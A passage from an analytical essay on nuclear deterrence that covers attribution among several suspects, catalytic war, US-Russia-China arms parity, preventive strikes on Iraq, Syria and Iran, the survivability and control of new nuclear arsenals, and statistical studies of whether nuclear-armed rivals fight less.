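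Baliga and colleagues show that if one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, every potential attacker attacks at least as often as before. After an attack, the defender suspects the more aggressive state more and the others less, so the others face less retaliation for the same attack. Deterrence between two states therefore depends partly on how a third behaves, even if it has no quarrel with either.

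Better evidence can overcome the problem, but it must be stronger when there are more suspects. Suppose there are *n* equally likely suspects, and the evidence is *L* times as likely to appear if the true culprit is guilty as if any one of the others is. The defender's confidence in the true culprit's guilt is then *L*/(*L* + *n* − 1). To reach 60 per cent, *L* must be at least 1.5(*n* − 1), which is 1.5 for two suspects, 3 for three and 10.5 for eight. A nuclear-armed victim would face eight suspects today if it could not rule any out, though in practice it could usually rule out most of them.

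Improving the evidence in the wrong way can weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough to punish apparent Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. As a result, more of the attacks that look Israeli are Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those too, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

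The model fits nuclear weapons less well than it fits computer viruses, because satellites can usually detect where a ballistic missile was launched, and few states could have fired it. Identifying the attacker is harder if the bomb arrives by ship or truck, or if the missile comes from a submarine in waters that several navies patrol. Investigators can study an explosion's debris for clues to its origin, but that takes time, and they need something to compare the debris with.

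### Starting a war between others

A catalytic war is one that a third actor sets off between two powers. The American strategist Herman Kahn discussed the danger in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), as France was becoming the fourth nuclear power. A third state might deceive one power into attacking the other, or draw a protector into its own quarrel.

A third state that wanted two rivals to destroy each other could secretly explode a bomb in one's capital and leave signs pointing to the other. Baliga and colleagues find that aggressive states are the most attractive to imitate, because victims already suspect them. American officials say Russian military intelligence attempted a similar deception in 2018, when it disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a cyberattack and used North Korean internet addresses to make North Korea look responsible. But the Americans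 did identify Russia, and a state planning a nuclear deception would have to consider that it might be identified too.

Such a plan would also work only if the culprit stayed hidden, the victim blamed the intended state, and the victim retaliated before learning the truth. If each step had a 30 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the plan would work less than 3 per cent of the time. A second-strike capability makes the last step less likely, because one explosion would not disarm the victim, which could therefore wait before retaliating. Deception is more dangerous when the victim's weapons are vulnerable, or when the victim is already in a crisis and expects an attack from the state being framed.

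A third nuclear power can draw in a protector without deception. South Africa planned to keep its bombs secret unless it faced a serious military threat, then reveal them privately to the United States and other Western powers. If they still did not help, it would announce the bombs publicly or test one. The plan was meant to obtain Western help, not to start a war between the superpowers. But the threat South Africa had in mind came from Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, so American intervention could have led to a confrontation with Moscow.

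### Waltz on third parties

Waltz thought that third parties generally make attackers more careful. He pointed out in 1981 that the Soviet Union had to worry that a move in Europe might lead Britain or France to retaliate, possibly setting off American forces too. It also had to worry about China. Such worries, he wrote, "at once complicate calculations and strengthen deterrence". The possibility of a catalytic war thus becomes a reason not to attack.

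There is some evidence for this view. In August 1969, during the border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Moscow evidently thought the answer mattered. The Soviet Union did not attack, though we cannot tell how much the American position influenced that decision.

Third powers add most to the protection of states that have weak arsenals or none, and very little to deterrence between two states that can each retaliate. If the victim retaliates with probability *p* and a third power does so independently with probability *q*, the attacker faces retaliation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is 10 per cent, the third power raises the probability of retaliation from 90 to 91 per cent if *p* is 90 per cent, and from 2 to about 12 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent.

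Waltz also addressed the fear that a radical Arab state might secretly explode a bomb in an Israeli city to block a peace settlement. He answered that its leaders could never be sure of remaining unidentified, and asked who would run that risk. He also thought that a weak nuclear state would have to fear punishment for what others did. If Libya had the bomb and someone attacked a third state anonymously, the victim might blame Libya and use the attack as an excuse to strike it. A nuclear-armed Libya would therefore have to be careful even about what it said.

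Baliga and colleagues describe a real mistake of this kind. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense discovered that someone was breaking into military computers. The department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

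The two accounts differ in how sure the victim must be of who attacked it before it strikes back. If it needs strong evidence, as in the 60 per cent example, additional suspects protect each other. If it will strike on weak evidence, perhaps because it is strong and already wants to attack one of the suspects, an unpopular weak state has reason to be careful. A powerful state with many missiles, such as Russia or China, has much less reason than Libya to worry about Waltz's warning, because striking it by mistake would be a disaster for the victim too.

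Waltz also mixes up two effects. The fear of wrongful punishment gives a state a reason to seem harmless, but it does not make it riskier for that state to attack in secret. A state that seems harmless may even be safer attacking in secret, because the victim will suspect others first. Waltz's argument about uncertainty is stronger, because a state considering a secret nuclear attack would have to accept some risk of destruction, which only a very large gain could justify.

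Waltz's two claims about escalation are hard to reconcile. He counted on the possibility that British or French retaliation might bring in the United States, but he also wrote that nuclear use by lesser powers would hardly trigger it elsewhere. Both can be true if they apply to different conflicts. A Soviet attack in Europe would have involved America's closest allies, whereas a nuclear exchange between two small states might not have drawn in either superpower. But many of today's potential nuclear states, such as Japan, South Korea and Poland, are American allies, so their wars would be more like the European case.

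### Why three powers cannot all have parity

A third power also changes how many weapons are enough. Two states can agree to have equal arsenals, and the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built their arms control treaties on that principle. Equality is harder to apply to three states if each wants to match the other two combined.

At most one of three nuclear-armed states can match its two rivals combined. Let the arsenals be *a*, *b* and *c*. If the first state matches the other two combined, *a* is at least *b* + *c*. If the second does too, *b* is at least *a* + *c*. Then *a* is at least *a* + 2*c*, which is impossible unless *c* is zero.

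If three nuclear powers each try to match the combined arsenals of the other two, none can catch up. Suppose each starts with 1,550 warheads and repeatedly builds up to its rivals' current total. All three have 3,100 after one round, 6,200 after two and 12,400 after three, but each still has only half as many as its rivals combined. Three-way parity is possible if each state aims only to equal its larger rival, rather than treating both as a single enemy. All three would then be satisfied with 1,550 warheads, and the race would not start.

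In Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* in 2022, the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued that China's build-up was ending a system with two dominant nuclear powers, which had helped prevent nuclear war for about 70 years. He thought the three great nuclear powers would probably enter an arms race. If China reached the 1,550 deployed warheads that the United States and Russia then allowed each other, American planners might want another 1,550 to match both rivals combined. Russian planners would probably want the same, and China would not give up its new equality.

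Krepinevich also thought a third nuclear power would make second-strike capability harder to maintain. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If the United States had 400 weapons left after a Chinese attack and used them to retaliate, it would have none left to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 surviving weapons, and arguably 3,100 before the attack. Krepinevich acknowledged that many of the surviving weapons might be on submarines, but noted that submarines eventually have to return to port.

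Krepinevich thought a third power could also make crises more dangerous. Intriligator and Brito had expected fear of the third power to hold an attacker back. But he pointed out that leaders who believe an attack is coming compare striking first with being struck first, rather than war with peace, and that a state that had lost much of its arsenal in an attack would be even more exposed to the third power than one that had fired first.

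Both effects are possible, and which one prevails depends on how much a first strike would reduce a state's losses. Suppose a state expects a loss of 90 if it strikes first and 100 if its enemy does. It should strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90 per cent likely. Now suppose a third power could exploit its weakness, adding 5 to its loss if it struck first and 20 if it were struck first. The threshold falls to 95/120, or 79 per cent, which is the effect Krepinevich feared. If the third power would add 20 either way, the threshold rises to 110/120, or 92 per cent. A third power thus makes a pre-emptive strike more tempting only if striking first gives enough protection against that power too. Weapons that can survive an attack reduce this advantage of striking first.

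### The United States, Russia and China in 2026

China is not yet close to nuclear parity with the United States and Russia. The stockpiles below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, which allow for up to 34 deployed Chinese warheads. The American deployment figure comes from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) and excludes about 100 tactical bombs in Europe. The Russian figure is a 2025 estimate given in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

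| State | Military stockpile | Deployed strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | about 1,718 |
| United States | 3,700 | about 1,670 |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 |

Russia's total stockpile of 4,400 warheads is slightly larger than the 4,320 held by the United States and China together. The United States has 1,320 fewer than Russia and China combined. If China reached 1,000 warheads and the other two stockpiles stayed the same, Russia would have 300 fewer than its two rivals combined, and the United States would have 1,700 fewer.

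Krepinevich's three equal powers are still a forecast, and how soon they might emerge is uncertain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Lieber and Press report in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that the Pentagon earlier projected at least 1,500 by 2035. But Kristensen and Korda think that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, a pace that would give it about 700 in 2030. SIPRI points out that even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now. However, China has more intercontinental missile launchers than either of them, so it could expand faster if it made more warheads.

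The limits on the two largest arsenals have already lapsed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits if the United States did, but President Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China.

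When New START expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no negotiations on reducing weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected a three-way reduction treaty because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and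 Russia.

China's objection is reasonable, but so is the American concern that a treaty with Russia alone would leave China free to build more weapons. The Arms Control Association suggests that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces. They would then not need to agree on the right ratio between those forces. But a freeze would hold China to about a seventh of the Russian stockpile, and China has refused to accept formal inferiority.

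### Retaliation instead of parity

Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (2023) that the United States can deter both countries with the forces it has and need not match their combined numbers. They cited Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who had said that year that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined. As in Waltz's argument, deterrence depends on how many weapons survive to retaliate, not on the ratio between arsenals.

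All three powers can meet this standard at once. If each hides enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on both rivals, none has to build more because another does, unless the new weapons would help that rival find and destroy the hidden ones. Even Krepinevich's figure of 800 surviving weapons is a fixed number, whereas a race in which each power tries to match the other two combined has no stopping point.

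The United States has about 970 warheads on submarine missiles. If half were at sea when an attack came, 485 would survive, even if the enemy destroyed every land-based missile and bomber. That is more than McNamara's 400 but well short of 800, though McNamara's standard was extremely demanding. A Chinese leader who expected to lose only 50 cities would still have strong reason not to attack, and Waltz would have thought that far fewer were enough.

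American plans call for more weapons mainly because the United States also aims at enemy nuclear forces. Acton's *Optimal Deterrence* explains that this policy, called counterforce targeting, is meant to limit the damage the United States would suffer in a war. Those forces are the most numerous targets, so every new Chinese or Russian missile creates a demand for more American warheads. Krepinevich described 230 new Chinese silos that satellite images had revealed in 2021. If planners assigned two warheads to each silo, those sites alone would require 460. China and Russia would see the additional warheads as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and might build more in turn.

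Acton recommends that the United States stop targeting enemy nuclear forces and aim only at conventional forces and the industries that support a war. He thinks an enemy's nuclear weapons are so hard to destroy that striking them would not limit the damage much, and that the threat of such strikes could push the enemy to use them early. He also doubts the United States would win an arms race. It could deploy about a thousand more warheads fairly quickly, but further large increases would probably have to wait until at least the early 2040s.

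Others think retaliation alone is not enough. In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two Nuclear Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf 2024), Greg Weaver argues that the United States must be able to deter large conventional attacks and limited nuclear ones by both rivals at once, and may need more deployed warheads to do it. The worry is that one rival might attack an American ally while the United States was fighting the other. Supporters of counterforce also hope that being able to limit damage at home would make it more believable that an American president would risk nuclear war for an ally.

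Glaser, Acton and Fetter have the better argument about attacks on the United States itself. No plausible Chinese build-up would let China and Russia destroy every American submarine at sea unless the two countries learned to find them. The case is less clear for allies, because extended deterrence depends on American willingness to fight for them as well as the ability to do so. But more warheads would do little to increase that willingness if enough Russian or Chinese weapons could survive an American attack and destroy American cities. Acton accepts that the United States needs weapons suited to limited strikes in a regional war, but thinks it already has them.

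Smaller arsenals can affect each other in the same way. India has two nuclear-armed rivals and is increasingly developing weapons that can reach all of China, but Pakistan has to plan for India using any new warheads against it instead. Krepinevich feared that China's expansion would lead India to build more and Pakistan to follow, although China's new weapons are mainly a response to the United States. He suggested that the three largest powers might have to keep much bigger arsenals, perhaps 6,000 deployed warheads each, to discourage states such as India and Pakistan from trying to catch up. That would require China to build almost ten times as many warheads as it has.

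## How new nuclear states have fared: preventive attack, survivable forces and control

Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States, but eight other countries have built nuclear weapons and kept them, and several more have tried. Their experience is a separate test of the three requirements for stable deterrence: nobody attacks a state while it is building its first bomb, its weapons can survive an attack, and nobody uses one by accident or without authorization.

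### Attacks on states without a bomb

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, published before the recent attacks on Iran, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or materials in non-nuclear states since 1941. Most of them came during wars that had other causes. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, however, came without warning, and their only purpose was to destroy a reactor.

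Governments have also planned attacks they did not carry out. President Kennedy seriously considered stopping China's programme by force, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta.

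| Target | Possible attacker | Date | Did the target have a bomb? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | early 1960s | No | No |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | At about that time | No |
| China | Soviet Union | 1969 | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | No | No |
| Iraq | Iran, then Israel | 1980, 1981 | No | Yes |
| Pakistan | India | 1982–87 | No, but close by the end | No |
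| North Korea | United States | 1994 | Probably not | No |
| Syria | Israel | 2007 | No | Yes |
| Iran | Israel and the United States | 2025, 2026 | No | Yes |

None of today's nine nuclear-armed states suffered a preventive strike while developing nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran were struck, and none of them has nuclear weapons. This pattern is weak evidence that strikes work, because attackers choose targets they think they can destroy. Iraq and Syria each had one main site, and neither was about to build a weapon.

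Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had a history of violent conflict. The estimated effect is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and a team that reran the analysis in 2020 got the same result. Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. Some leaders did cite these fears. Indian officials worried about condemnation in the 1980s, and President George W. Bush refused to order a US strike on the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". But such worries seem to matter less when a government thinks the other country's bomb would threaten its survival.

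This partly supports Sagan, because states that try to build a bomb risk attack more often than Waltz's theory would suggest. But Sagan expected the pressure for preventive war to come mainly from soldiers, whereas elected civilians ordered the Israeli and American strikes. A few cases do fit his expectation. The Soviet defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, reportedly wanted to destroy China's nuclear sites in 1969, and Sagan suspected that an Indian army chief hoped to provoke a war with Pakistan in 1987. On the whole, though, civilian control over the attacker's armed forces has done little to protect states that are building a bomb.

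### Whether the raid on Iraq worked

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osiraq reactor in less than two minutes on 7 June 1981. Supporters of preventive attack often cite the raid as a success, but Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by much.

Reiter's first reason is that the reactor was poor at making plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq five years to make by the CIA's estimate but less than eight months by Israel's. These estimates also assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq diverting the plutonium. French technicians worked at the site every day, and diverting enough for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements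 of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. If France had found out, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

Roger Richter, a former inspector, was less confident. He argued that Iraq could keep inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for some months in 1980, or make plutonium between their visits. Reiter answers that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreign staff. This answer is good for the early years, but it depends on France continuing to care more about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than about keeping a valuable customer.

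Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that the raid also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter reports that Saddam Hussein had told his scientists to build a weapon as early as December 1979, so the intention probably came before the raid even if an organized effort did not. According to declassified papers reported by The Independent (2021), the State Department's intelligence branch thought at the time that the raid might have done more harm than good.

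Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, defended the raid, arguing that it delayed Iraq just long enough to keep it from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. He may be right, but only if Iraq could have made plutonium at Osiraq for several years without being caught. Iraq's defeat in that war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Bombing alone would not have been enough, because it missed several sites that the United States did not know about.

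The attack on Syria seems a clearer success. Syria bulldozed the ruins at Al Kibar and is not known to have started again, although civil war broke out four years later and would have made a new programme difficult anyway. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why the two cases differ from each other and from Iran. A country with one imported reactor may decide that starting again is not worth it. A country that can make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and has scientists and officials with a stake in doing so. In 2011 the brief warned that an attack could speed up an Iranian bomb.

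### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that Israel had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. On 22 June the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The operation involved 125 aircraft, including B-2 bombers that carry 30,000-pound bombs, according to the American think tank CFR. The attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

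The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a third round of talks, and began a much larger war. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes attacks on Iran's leaders, armed forces and missile factories, and President Trump said he hoped for regime change. The attackers did little new damage to the enrichment plants. The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing a study of satellite images, reported that they concentrated on places where Iran may have been working on the weapon itself, such as the partly underground Min Zadai complex, the Taleghan 2 explosives site and university laboratories. A ceasefire began on 7 April, according to JINSA's *Iran War Update* (2026), but American forces were striking Iran again by July.

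Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to nine to twelve months, and they had not changed it by May 2026, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, which did the satellite study, thinks the 2026 attacks probably added significantly to the time. The disagreement may be about which step is slowest. If Iran would need most of a year to recover and enrich its uranium, it could rebuild a workshop in the meantime, so losing the workshop would not delay the bomb.

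Iran's enriched uranium is the biggest problem. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) puts the stock at about 440 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent, which is enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Iran keeps most of it as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, probably in tunnels at Isfahan. A preliminary deal in June called for Iran to at least dilute the uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In November a senior Iranian official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

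The bombing also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and have still not seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission in November that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

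A six-month delay achieves little if the attack makes a government even slightly more determined to build a bomb. Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance each year of deciding to build one, and would then need six months to do it. Its chance of having a bomb within five years is about 21 per cent. An attack that lengthens the work to a year lowers this to 19 per cent. But if the attack also raises the yearly chance of deciding to 6 per cent, the five-year chance becomes 22 per cent, slightly higher than without an attack. The attackers can bomb again, as they did in Iran in 2026. Waltz had said that a preventive attacker would have to either repeat its attack or occupy the country, and he has been right about Iran so far.

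We do not yet know whether the attacks will lead Iran to build a bomb. They clearly slowed its nuclear work. They set Iran back more than the raid on Osiraq set Iraq back, because they destroyed machines that Iran was already using. But Iraq's secret programme took a decade to come close to a bomb, so the fact that Iran has not built one after eighteen months is weak evidence that the attacks succeeded.

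### States that already had a bomb

Attacks on a state's nuclear sites become much rarer once it has a bomb, and no country has yet tried to destroy another's arsenal. But several governments have considered strikes, so Waltz went too far in calling preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine". The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge for Osiraq, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, all of which missed by a long way.

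Nobody has attacked North Korea since it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but nobody attacked it before then either. People often contrast North Korea with Iran to show that a bomb protects its owner, but this history weakens that argument. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, and the crisis ended in a diplomatic agreement. Fuhrmann says American officials held back partly because of the military consequences. North Korea's artillery could already hit Seoul, so it could do terrible damage without a bomb.

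North Korea therefore shows that a state can survive the years when it is most exposed to preventive attack if it can threaten heavy conventional retaliation. Few states have a rival's capital within artillery range. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons themselves, though they may have mattered in 2017, when North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States and American officials discussed a limited strike. The comparison with Iran could still encourage other governments to build a bomb, whether or not the comparison is sound.

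Sagan's argument about preventive attack is stronger for states that are still building a bomb. The record moderately favours Waltz on states that already have one, but the Soviet Union's plans against China are the only serious test of a small, new arsenal against a much stronger enemy.

### How long it took to build forces that could survive

A liquid-fuel missile usually has to stand in the open while its crew fuels it, often for an hour or more. A solid-fuel missile on a truck can stay hidden until shortly before launch. The date when a state first fielded such a missile that could reach a main rival is a rough guide to when its force became hard to destroy. The dates below are approximate.

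| State | First test | Mobile solid-fuel missile | Years after first test | First patrol by a submarine with nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1964 | 1991 | 27 | about 2015 |
| India | 1974 | 2007 | 33 | 2018 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 2003 | 5 | none known |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2017 | 11 | none known |

India took nine years instead of 33 if we count from its 1998 tests. China looks slower if we count until it could threaten the American mainland with a mobile missile, in about 2007. Pakistan was quick partly because China helped it, so its example may not apply to a country without similar help.

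China and India were slow to build survivable nuclear forces, but not mainly because of the military neglect Sagan expected. M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in 2010 that China's leaders thought a few weapons would be enough, and that political turmoil kept its officers from developing a nuclear strategy. Gaurav Kampani found in 2014 that Indian prime ministers had restricted knowledge of the nuclear program to a tiny group of scientists and officials. The air force knew so little that India could not reliably have delivered a weapon for years after it had one. In India's case, strict civilian control, which Sagan recommends, caused the delay.

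China's missile force is a better example for Sagan. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and some silos with lids that did not open properly. Officers or contractors who cheat like this weaken the country's deterrent for their own gain, much as organization theory predicts.

These states relied on hiding their forces while they were weak. China put missiles in caves and built dummy silos. Pakistan moved its weapons to new secret sites after the attacks of September 2001, when it feared that the United States or India might try to seize them. North Korea has launched missiles from trains and from under a lake.

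Mobility protects a missile only if the enemy's information is out of date. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an enemy warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys everything within 3 kilometres, or about 28 square kilometres, the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to be sure of hitting one launcher. If the warheads arrive after ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres, and eight are enough to cover it. Launchers that have to stay on roads are even easier to find. As satellites and drones improve, a state whose mobile missiles were safe in 2010 may therefore be vulnerable by 2030, even if it makes no mistakes.

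No enemy took advantage of the long periods when these arsenals were vulnerable. On this requirement, the record moderately supports Waltz's view that an attacker must be nearly certain of success. The support is not stronger because most of these states had few rivals able to attempt a disarming attack.

### Keeping control of the weapons

Peter Feaver described the central problem of control in 1992. Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but most measures that help achieve one goal make the other harder. If only the president has the codes, a mutinous general cannot fire, but an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing the president. Giving the codes to local commanders makes retaliation more certain but also increases the risk of a launch that nobody ordered. Feaver thought this conflict would be acute for new nuclear states,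 because a small force near a hostile neighbour is easy to cut off from its leaders.

Suppose three officers hold launch codes. Each has a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack and a 0.1 per cent chance of trying to fire without orders. If these chances are independent, different launch rules give very different results.

| Who can fire | Chance that the state can retaliate | Chance of an unauthorized launch |
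|---|---|---|
| Any one officer | 97% | 3 in 1,000 |
| Any two together | 78% | 3 in a million |
| Only all three together | 34% | 1 in a billion |

Requiring two officers to agree seems well worth the drawbacks when they decide independently, but less so in a coup, when officers conspire.

David Karl (1996) and Jordan Seng (1997) replied to pessimists such as Feaver and Sagan. Karl argued that the pessimists had generalized from the superpowers, while new nuclear states had kept small forces at low readiness, often with the weapons unassembled. Seng agreed with Waltz that small arsenals are easier to guard, and added that states which protect their weapons by hiding them do not have to retaliate quickly. On this view, such states do not need high readiness and so largely escape the conflict Feaver described.

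India and Pakistan have mostly behaved as Karl and Seng expected. In India, only a council headed by the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. For many years civilian scientists kept the nuclear cores while the armed forces kept the missiles and aircraft, so neither could use a weapon alone. Pakistan also seems to store warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, and requires at least two people to approve any use. But its army runs the system in practice, and a constitutional amendment in November 2025 put a new strategic command under an army officer.

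Hiding weapons can also make them harder to guard, as Sagan warned. In 2011 *The Atlantic* reported that Pakistan sometimes moved nuclear weapons through ordinary traffic in lightly guarded vans to hide them from American and Indian intelligence. Pakistan denied the report. If it was true, Pakistan made the weapons easier to steal by trying to protect them from air attack.

Political turmoil has tested control of the weapons in other new nuclear states. In April 1961, a year after France's first test, generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle while a French bomb was at a test site in the Sahara. France exploded it during the revolt, and some historians think the government wanted to keep it from the rebels. In October 1969 the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on alert, including the missile units, apparently before Mao Zedong had approved it. Neither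 government lost a weapon, but both had only a few then. Neither episode fits Waltz's belief that states in turmoil would not have a bomb.

The clearest accident came on 9 March 2022, when the Indian air force launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew 124 kilometres inside the country in less than four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu, killing nobody. India did not admit the launch until two days later. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, then dismissed three officers for not following procedures. The two countries' agreement to warn each other of ballistic missile tests does not cover cruise missiles.

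The BrahMos had no nuclear warhead, so the accident does not show that India's custody of its nuclear weapons is poor. But it happened in a professional force under civilian control, and Pakistan could not at first have known what the missile carried. Pakistan waited, which was easier because there was no crisis. It might not have waited if the accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, when India fired the same type of missile at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that his government had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of those missiles was nuclear.

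So far the record on control slightly favours Karl and Seng. No new nuclear state is known to have lost a weapon or fired one without authority. But most of what we know about American accidents came from archives opened decades later, and Pakistan, China and North Korea have not opened theirs, so some of the difference from the American record may be due to secrecy.

Their argument also depends on states keeping their weapons few and unready, and that is changing. India now has submarines that must carry complete weapons to be able to retaliate, and missiles in sealed canisters that can hold a warhead in peacetime. Pakistan has developed a short-range missile for use against Indian troops, which local commanders might have to fire quickly. North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. The law resolves Feaver's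 conflict in favour of readiness, and the attacks on Iran's leaders in February 2026 gave North Korea another reason to make that choice.

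## Whether nuclear-armed rivals fight less

Waltz accepted some risk from accidents and crude arsenals because he expected a large benefit, fewer and smaller wars between nuclear-armed states. Political scientists have tried to measure that benefit by comparing how often nuclear-armed states and other states fight, and their estimates range from an enormous benefit to none.

### What the statistical studies found

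Many of these studies use the Correlates of War project's list of militarized disputes, which include threats, shows of force, clashes and full wars. Researchers usually count in pair-years, so 20 pairs of states followed for ten years make 200 observations.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states from 1885 to 2000, more than 600,000 pair-years. He found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, wars and lesser disputes were more likely. He also found that states in nuclear-armed pairs took more risks in minor disputes, so Waltz and Sagan could each find support in his results.

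Bell and Miller (2015) pointed out in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that earlier work had estimated that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. That estimate is implausibly large, since it implies that two states that would otherwise fight once a century would fight once in 270 million years. Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and neither more nor less prone to minor conflict. Pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more minor conflict but not more war. Nuclear weapons may still affect the likelihood of war, because there may be too little data to detect an effect.

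*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyzed the data with more allowance for differences between pairs of states. It found weaker evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners and stronger evidence that they deter, since nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the targets of disputes.

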